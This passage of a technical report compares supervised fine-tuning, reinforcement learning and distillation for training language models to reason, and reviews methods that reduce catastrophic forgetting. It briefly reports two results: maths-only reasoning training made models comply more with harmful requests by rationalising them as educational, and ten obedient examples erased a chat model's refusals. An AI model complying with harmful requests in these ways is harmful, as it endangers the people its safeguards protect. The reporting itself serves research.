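For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had a Google Gemini model solve each of them. They removed faulty examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. It raised the number of AIME 2024 problems the model answered correctly from 8 to 15 out of 30.

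Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 right answers and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 11. The test had only 30 problems, so these comparisons are rough. The team's 95% interval for the effect of using the full set runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 20, so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

The team deliberately skipped the third step of the usual procedure. Its automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the student can't have improved mainly by learning right answers.

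Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They kept problems that even strong reasoning models often failed, and chose correct solutions that explained the difficult steps and checked their own work. Starting from the same Qwen2.5 model, they raised its AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. (The two teams report different starting scores, probably because one took a single answer per problem and the other averaged 16.)

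The choice of training problems and solutions had a large effect on the student's scores. After training on 500 past AIME problems, the student scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than after training on easier problems. Some of that gain may come from practising on the same kind of test, but the student trained on the harder set also scored highest on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. In a separate experiment that used the same 500 problems with different solutions, training on the best-written solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

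Both teams conclude that their models already had most of the ability before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *LIMA* (2023) had argued something similar about following instructions, also using 1,000 examples.

Ye's team tested this by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the Qwen2.5 model, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality maths and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The older model presumably scored lower before fine-tuning too, but 817 examples couldn't make up for its weaker pretraining.

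### Eight hundred thousand solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used far more data to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only those that were correct, readable and in a single language. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation. The full set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on it using only SFT, without any RL.

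| Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training, as measured for s1 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 solutions (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| 817 solutions (LIMO) | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| 800,000 examples (DeepSeek) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| RL alone (DeepSeek) | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

With 1,000 examples, s1 got about half the AIME improvement that DeepSeek got with 800 times as many, and more than four fifths of the MATH-500 improvement. For ordinary competition problems like those in MATH-500, then, the model needed to learn little more than how to use abilities it already had. The larger set still added a lot on AIME, where it could have taught the model something new or made an existing ability more reliable.

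The rows differ in their teachers as well as in the number of examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-parameter models, each trained on 17,000 examples, that scored 43.3% and 63.3% on AIME.

An ability that was "already in the model" may also have come from reasoning written by other models rather than ordinary human text, since training data could include such reasoning by late 2024. DeepSeek guarded against this by applying RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So a model can develop such reasoning without having seen it from a reasoning model, but the score is far lower than those in the table.

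### The case that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into the number 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rules. These are the results for the text-only versions:

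| Score under the changed rules | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, share of steps right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

A model that picked its moves at random should do better than 1.3%, so the SFT model probably kept giving the compass directions it had memorised. However, both methods started from a model that had already had some SFT, and Chu and colleagues found that RL needed this first stage to stabilise the model's output format.

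Chu's experiment is weaker evidence about training on long worked solutions, because its SFT examples didn't contain any. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can generalise at least as well as RL when the training data are suitable.

Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with RL gave SFT too little data. In their RL runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made eight attempts at each maths problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one solution per problem. With one solution per problem, SFT matched RL on maths but did worse on twelve other reasoning tasks. When they trained with as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT nearly matched RL on the other tasks. It fully matched RL there when they added 98,000 incorrect attempts, which may still contain useful steps.

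The best SFT result beat RL, but 90% of its training solutions came from the model already trained with RL. SFT was transferring what that model had learned through RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without RL.

Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model trained on a stronger teacher's solutions scored 1.1%. A score that far below guessing suggests that the latter model often failed to give a usable answer. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages over the twelve tasks.

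### From maths to other fields

Developers care a great deal whether training on maths helps elsewhere, because maths answers are easy to check and most other work isn't. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared many existing models and found that gains in maths carried over to other fields after reinforcement learning (RL) but mostly not after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A controlled experiment that used only maths problems showed the same difference.

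Ren, Wang and colleagues began by reproducing that result in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). They fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 20,480 correct maths solutions for one pass. Its maths scores improved a lot, its scores on other reasoning improved less, and it got worse at following instructions. They then trained for eight passes over the same data. Many scores outside maths fell early in training, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Someone who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

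To see what was carrying over, they also varied the training data, again with about 20,000 examples each time:

| Training data | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with the full chain of thought | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same maths, final write-up only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
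| The same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with the full chain of thought | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It requires no advanced maths, only trying combinations, noticing dead ends and going back. Yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score, while training on clean write-ups of real competition problems hardly raised it. Training on 20,000 coding solutions also raised the score, to 60.3%.

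This is the best evidence that fine-tuning on long solutions teaches a way of working, which the model then applies to knowledge it already has. A weaker model, InternLM2.5 with 20 billion parameters, improved from only 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same Countdown training. That fits this explanation, because knowing how to search doesn't help much if none of the approaches the model tries are any good.

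The same persistence can carry over to tasks where it is unwanted. After training on full chains of thought, Ren's models were much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data contained only maths. Rationalisations for complying, such as that the request was for educational purposes, appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the write-ups alone and 6% before training.

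### Small students and strong teachers

A small model doesn't necessarily learn more from a better teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long solutions or from larger teachers. They learned more from a mix of long and short solutions, or from a mix of larger and smaller models' solutions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists several later studies with similar findings.

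In Ren's experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data that greatly helped the 14-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Its answers also stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully.

DeepSeek's results seem to contradict this. Its smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from a teacher hundreds of times larger and scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it was trained on about 40 times as many examples as Ren's models. Ren and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues, who found that training small models on a limited number of long solutions made them wordier and less accurate, and that more data reversed the damage. DeepSeek's small model also had a higher rating than GPT-4o on Codeforces programming contests, but it scored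 well below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so its advantage did not extend to every benchmark.

Even for a larger student, the strongest teacher may not be the best. When Hou's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one solution per problem, it generalised better from the solutions of its own RL-trained version than from those of a stronger 14-billion-parameter model. A mixture of 70% RL-trained-version solutions and 30% 14-billion-parameter-model solutions worked best. The student probably learns more easily from steps close to those it would have taken itself.

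### Does performance rise smoothly with more examples?

The s1 team and Hou's team each tried only a few dataset sizes, so their results show only roughly how reasoning ability grows with the number of example solutions. In the s1 experiments, 1,000 examples produced most of the gain in maths, and 59 times as many added little that the test could detect. Hou's larger sets, of about 10,000, 39,000 and 138,000 examples, also made little difference to maths, but scores on other reasoning tasks rose with each increase in size.

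Hou and colleagues think the extra data helped because it covered rarer methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, a few very common and most rare. Student models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often on unrelated questions, and got more questions right using those methods. If Hou and colleagues are right, each method could have its own threshold while the average rises smoothly, much as in Michaud's theory of pretraining.

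Training several times on a small set of examples can work better than training once on a larger set. In Ren's experiments, going through 2,500 solutions eight times gave an AIME score of 61.7%, while going through 20,000 once gave 48.0% for the same number of training steps. Going through all 20,000 eight times gave 66.0%. A developer who plots scores against dataset size without controlling for repetition could mistake too little training for too little data.

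The differences between student models are larger. Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 ended 47 points apart on AIME after identical fine-tuning, and Ren's smallest and largest models also responded very differently. Fine-tuning seems to help much more once a model has enough knowledge from pretraining, but with so few models tested, the benefit could just as well rise steeply and continuously with that knowledge. Either pattern makes forecasting difficult, because fine-tuning a small or older model could show almost no effect even if the same thousand examples would greatly improve the next one.

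### SFT beside RL and distillation

DeepSeek trained R1 itself with SFT on a few thousand examples written in a readable, conversational style, then RL, then SFT on the 800,000 examples, and finally RL again. It also trained a version called R1-Zero with RL alone, and comparing the two shows roughly what the other stages were for. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, barely less than R1's 79.8%. But it mixed languages in its reasoning, and it scored only 46.6% on following instructions, compared with R1's 83.3%. So in the large model, most of the skill at maths came from RL, and the other stages made the model usable.

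Distillation worked much better than RL for a smaller model. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on AIME by imitating R1, but only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL alone. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

In 2026, Microsoft AI relied even more on RL to train MAI-Thinking-1. The model had not been trained on reasoning traces before RL began, and the company used no solutions from other developers' models. The company argues that distilled abilities come faster but are harder to steer and less robust, which would limit later RL. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a developer can build a strong reasoner without a stronger teacher. The training still included imitation through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

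Raschka says SFT is still important but limited by the cost of written answers, whereas RL with checkable answers can use far more data. A stronger model can write the answers cheaply, but someone has to train that model first. It is harder to tell how the developers of the very best models divide training between SFT and RL, since companies such as Anthropic keep the details confidential.

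## Can a model learn hard reasoning without losing what pretraining taught it?

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can make a model much better at hard problems, but it changes weights that also hold what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. The loss can be severe, but several methods reduce it, and some of the knowledge that seems lost is still in the model.

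### Why new training damages old skills

A language model uses many of the same weights for different skills, such as French, chemistry and programming. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that when a network learns tasks one after another, training on a new task changes weights that the old one depends on.

Fine-tuning computes the loss only on the tokens of the chosen solutions. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on maths solutions by 0.01 and raise the loss on French text by 1. Training makes the change anyway, because the data contains no French and the damage doesn't affect the loss. In pretraining, the model would soon have trained on more French text, which would have repaired the damage.

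### Losses after reasoning training

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on maths problems alone. They trained one version to imitate a stronger model's solutions and another by RL with a reward for right answers.

| | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
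| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Average of the last four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT cut the average score on non-reasoning tasks by more than half, while RL raised it. But some of the drop probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge. In HaluEval, the model judges whether an answer contains made-up information, so guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it usually failed to give a usable answer. Longer training might also have reversed some of the drop, as it did in Ren's experiments.

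Fine-tuning on even a small dataset can weaken a model's existing abilities. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMO's 817 maths solutions lowered its MMLU-Pro results in all 14 subject areas. They fell by 12% in engineering, 6% in physics, 0.1% in business and 0.9% in maths itself.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a much larger loss: general scores fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. The loss matters most when one request needs both old and new skills. In one test, fine-tuning raised the share of correct maths answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the format the user had asked for. The paper's remedy is to keep the original model and use the fine-tuned one as context for it, which requires running both.

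An unchanged average can also hide forgetting. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counted the questions that went from right to wrong. It found low to moderate forgetting overall when pretrained models received SFT or RL, and larger gains in maths and logic. Reasoning training thus risks severe forgetting but does not always cause it.

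### Erased knowledge and hidden knowledge

A lower score could mean that training erased the knowledge, or that the model still has it but doesn't use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, devised a test to distinguish the two. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

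The team took copies of the model saved at different points, retrained each for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Because the halves did not overlap, retraining could not supply the answers to the test questions. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. A copy from the end of training recovered to 96%, although it had scored only about 20% before this retraining. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had mostly lost the ability to produce them when asked.

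Something similar happened with refusals in a chat version of Llama 2. Ten training examples that presented the model as completely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found one way facts become hidden. They trained a small transformer on two sets of facts with different possible answers, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, came back as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the first set again, so that knowledge must have survived the collapse.

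The questions about old and new facts have a similar form, so early training shifts the model's internal representations of all of them in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts remain distinct from each other, but the model favours the new answers over the old ones. Later, the model has to tell the new facts apart. The shared shift makes this harder because a transformer rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large shared part leaves less room for the details that identify one fact. Training then partly undoes the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. The slow decline afterwards comes from separate changes to each fact's representation, which do erase knowledge.

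Palit's team tested this in OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters. When they taught it random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered. Recall did not recover when they taught it which companies make various real products. The type of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never removed it. The team then removed the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts but made the model worse at recalling the new ones.

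### Replaying old text

The most direct remedy is to make damage to old skills count in the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the old skills. Replay means mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that making pretraining data just 1% of the mixture reduced forgetting.

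Many developers who fine-tune open models don't have the original pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the model can generate a substitute. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalizing changes to its predictions on those passages. It learned Verilog with almost no loss on three tests of general knowledge and science.

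With pretraining text from a different model, penalising changes in the Llama model's predictions reduced forgetting, but training the model to predict that text made forgetting worse than having no replay. The text was probably so unfamiliar that the model had to learn it too.

Replay adds computation to each step because the model has to process old text as well as new. It can still save time overall by letting a developer use a higher learning rate and take fewer steps without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes.

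Replay can't add capacity to a model that has already used all of it. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute. Even with replay, this model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss. They did not test replay with long chains of thought, so replay may work less well for hard reasoning.

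### Protecting weights and adding small matrices

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the 2016 paper introduced, needs no old data while the model learns the new task. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old one:

total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ is its importance, which measures how strongly the model's old outputs respond to a small change in that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its importance is 100 and 0.005 if its importance is 1. The network can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old task.

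*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares the original paper's title, tested EWC on altered images of handwritten digits. EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly slower to learn new tasks. It also requires storing the old weights and their importance values, which takes about 56 GB for a model with 14 billion parameters at 2 bytes per number. A developer has to compute the importance values first.

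LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It adds the product BA to a weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A developer can restore the original model by removing the addition.

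While the addition is active, though, it can disrupt old skills as much as any other change. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on maths text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They tested only one small model at one learning rate, and that low rate may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher one. Still, the result shows that changing few numbers doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

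### RL's Razor

RL often damages old skills less than SFT, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a reason in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained many versions with different settings for both RL and SFT, so they could compare versions equally good at the new task. They measured the language model's forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to its training.

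As the RL versions improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT versions' scores on those benchmarks fell further as they improved at the new task, and on maths even small gains came with a sharp drop.

A model can usually do well at a new task in many ways, some closer than others to what it already does. The "razor" is the principle that RL tends to find the closest one. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly raises the probability of answers that were already fairly likely. SFT pulls the model towards whatever is in the training examples, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

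The researchers measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

P and Q are two sets of probabilities for the possible answers y. The divergence is zero if they are identical, and large if P often gives answers that Q considers very unlikely. Here is an example with one wrong answer and two correct ones:

| | Wrong answer | Correct form A | Correct form B | Accuracy | KL from the original model |
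|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 0 |
| After reinforcing its own correct answers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.69 |
| After training it to give only B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 2.30 |

In the second row, both correct answers become twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. In the third, B becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the one in the third row has moved much further from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution with the smallest divergence from where it started.

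The table puts the trained model first in the formula, as the proof does. The paper's empirical law puts the original model first and averages the divergence over questions from the new task. Calculated that way, both values in this example would be infinite, because the trained models never give the original's wrong answer. If both kept a 2% chance of the wrong answer, and the second also kept a 2% chance of A, the values would be 1.27 and 2.58, which ranks the two models in the same order as the table.

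The researchers first tested the law on a small network that classified digits and pictures of clothes. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total size of the weight changes explained only 34%, and a version weighted by importance, as in EWC, explained 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

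The best evidence that divergence matters comes from experiments that changed the SFT training data. The team calculated the set of correct digit labels closest to the network's original predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. So the source of the answers affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

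Huan and colleagues found a similar difference in their larger model. On maths problems, RL mainly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also affected many words unrelated to the task.

### Why the model's own attempts help

RL differs from SFT in several ways, so researchers have tried to isolate the one that reduces forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some RL methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of the paper's tests. *RL's Razor* used no such penalty when training its language models, and found that learning from failed attempts wasn't the cause either. The reduction came from training on answers generated by the current version of the model, which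 researchers call on-policy data.

The data don't have to be completely fresh. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers sampled from the model at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. Sampling only from the original model was not enough, which is surprising because in the example above, the original model's correct answers would be 80% A and 20% B, the closest solution. Perhaps training repeatedly on a fixed sample makes the model too sure of those particular answers.

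RL requires a way to check answers and many attempts at each question (*RL's Razor* used 64), and it can be slow. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions faster with SFT, but RL preserved more of the attention heads that the model's earlier skills relied on.

### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use the model's own attempts when there are worked examples but no automatic check:

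1. Give the model a question, and let it write an answer.
2. Give a second copy of the model, the teacher, the same question along with an expert's worked example.
3. For each token the first copy wrote, compare its probabilities with the teacher's.
4. Train the first copy to match the teacher more closely.

The teacher's only advantage is the information in its context. On a test of using software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with one. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with ordinary SFT, so a better solution existed much closer to the original than the one SFT produced.

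Self-distillation let one model learn three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, whereas SFT damaged each skill when training moved to the next. Self-distillation also taught facts more thoroughly. After training on news of natural disasters from 2025, the self-distilled model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, compared with 80% for the SFT model.

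Self-distillation can also protect reasoning that a model already has. The team trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions whose sample answers contained no chain of thought. After SFT, its answers were shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, its answers kept most of their length and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

But Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model this way. The teacher is the same model, so it tends to answer in its usual style even when given an example. The method also takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, where the model learned too little from the example, but beat SFT by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion.

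Two papers from July 2026 suggest that self-distillation has limits. *Denser ≠ Better* argues mathematically that it causes extra forgetting when the teacher's answers differ from the closest good solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* links failures in reasoning models to the suppression of forks, the points where a solution could go in several directions. Suppressing forks could seriously hurt performance on hard problems, which often require a model to abandon one approach and try another.

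### Tokens the model confidently disagrees with

Answers written by people or other models contain tokens that the model being trained would almost never produce. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that most forgetting comes from those tokens where the model also gives a different token a very high probability. For example, it may put nearly all its probability on "ball" when the training text has "truncated icosahedron". The model's own answers rarely contain such tokens. When the team left these tokens out of the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared.

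Their method, EAFT, keeps every token but gives it less weight when the model is certain:

loss = −Σ Hₜ × log P(yₜ)

P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives the correct token. Hₜ measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its 20 most likely tokens, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives a wrong token 98% and the correct one 2%. Ordinary SFT adds 3.9 to the loss, but Hₜ is only 0.03, so EAFT adds about 0.13. If the model instead gives four tokens 25% each, including the correct one, Hₜ is 0.46. SFT then adds 1.4, and EAFT adds 0.64.

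Diao's team trained three models on 19,000 correct maths solutions. These are the changes in points, with general ability averaged over three benchmarks:

| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with a KL penalty | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion: maths | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion: general ability | −4.6 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| GLM4, 9 billion: maths | +5.6 | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| GLM4, 9 billion: general ability | −6.0 | −6.1 | −3.9 |
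| Qwen2.5, 32 billion: maths | +22.7 | +9.8 | +21.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion: general ability | −3.2 | −3.9 | −1.1 |

EAFT reduced the gain in maths by at most a point and avoided between a third and four fifths of the loss in general ability. Unlike RL, it doesn't require the model to generate new attempts. But it will probably be poor at correcting mistakes the model is sure about, because it largely ignores the tokens where the model is confidently wrong.

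### Evidence that RL forgets too

Most of the evidence in RL's favour comes from training on one task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-reading Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen. GRPO and GSPO are standard RL methods, and CPO is the team's own.

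| Average score | Each task, just after learning it | The same tasks after all five | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but the model trained with GSPO, an RL method, lost 14 points on the tasks it had learned and almost nine points on other benchmarks. Small shifts on each task can add up over several tasks, so a result from one round of training is weak evidence of how much a model will forget if developers keep updating it.

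Luo and colleagues also explain why a penalty on KL divergence often disappoints. Such penalties usually compare the old and new models on questions from the new task, but forgetting happens on old ones. The team proved a limit on the loss of average reward on an old task:

loss ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token, measured on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. For chains of thought of up to 10,000 tokens, the same guarantee requires a divergence a hundred times smaller, so the formula has little practical use for long reasoning. It does suggest why Marek's penalty worked well, since Marek's team applied the penalty to text like the old data.

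Divergence on the new task can thus predict forgetting in some experiments, but it is not a reliable way to control it. It also sometimes fails as a predictor. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that models that diverged more also forgot more on one dataset, but often forgot less on another. Each setting had only six training runs, so those reversals could be due to chance.

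CPO is similar to EWC but needs less computation. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises later changes to them, so the developer doesn't have to calculate their importance separately. Marking random weights instead barely helped. CPO's average on other benchmarks rose above the original model's, but that average includes a 19-point drop on RealworldQA, a test of understanding everyday scenes.

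### Do larger models forget less?

The evidence on how model size affects forgetting is mixed. Marek and colleagues found that among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, both with and without replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that fine-tuning erased up to 80% of the progress small models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more.

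But when *RL's Razor* compared SFT on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities and lost just as much of them for the same gain on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most capabilities, though small models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The two that favour larger models measured loss on pretraining text, which should reflect a model's capacity for new knowledge. The other two tested skills in finished models, where scores can also fall because the model stops using what it knows, and extra capacity doesn't necessarily prevent that.

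A larger model does not always have more spare capacity. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on so much text that it may have less than a smaller model trained on far less. If so, training small models for longer also makes it harder to teach them something new without losing what they already learned.
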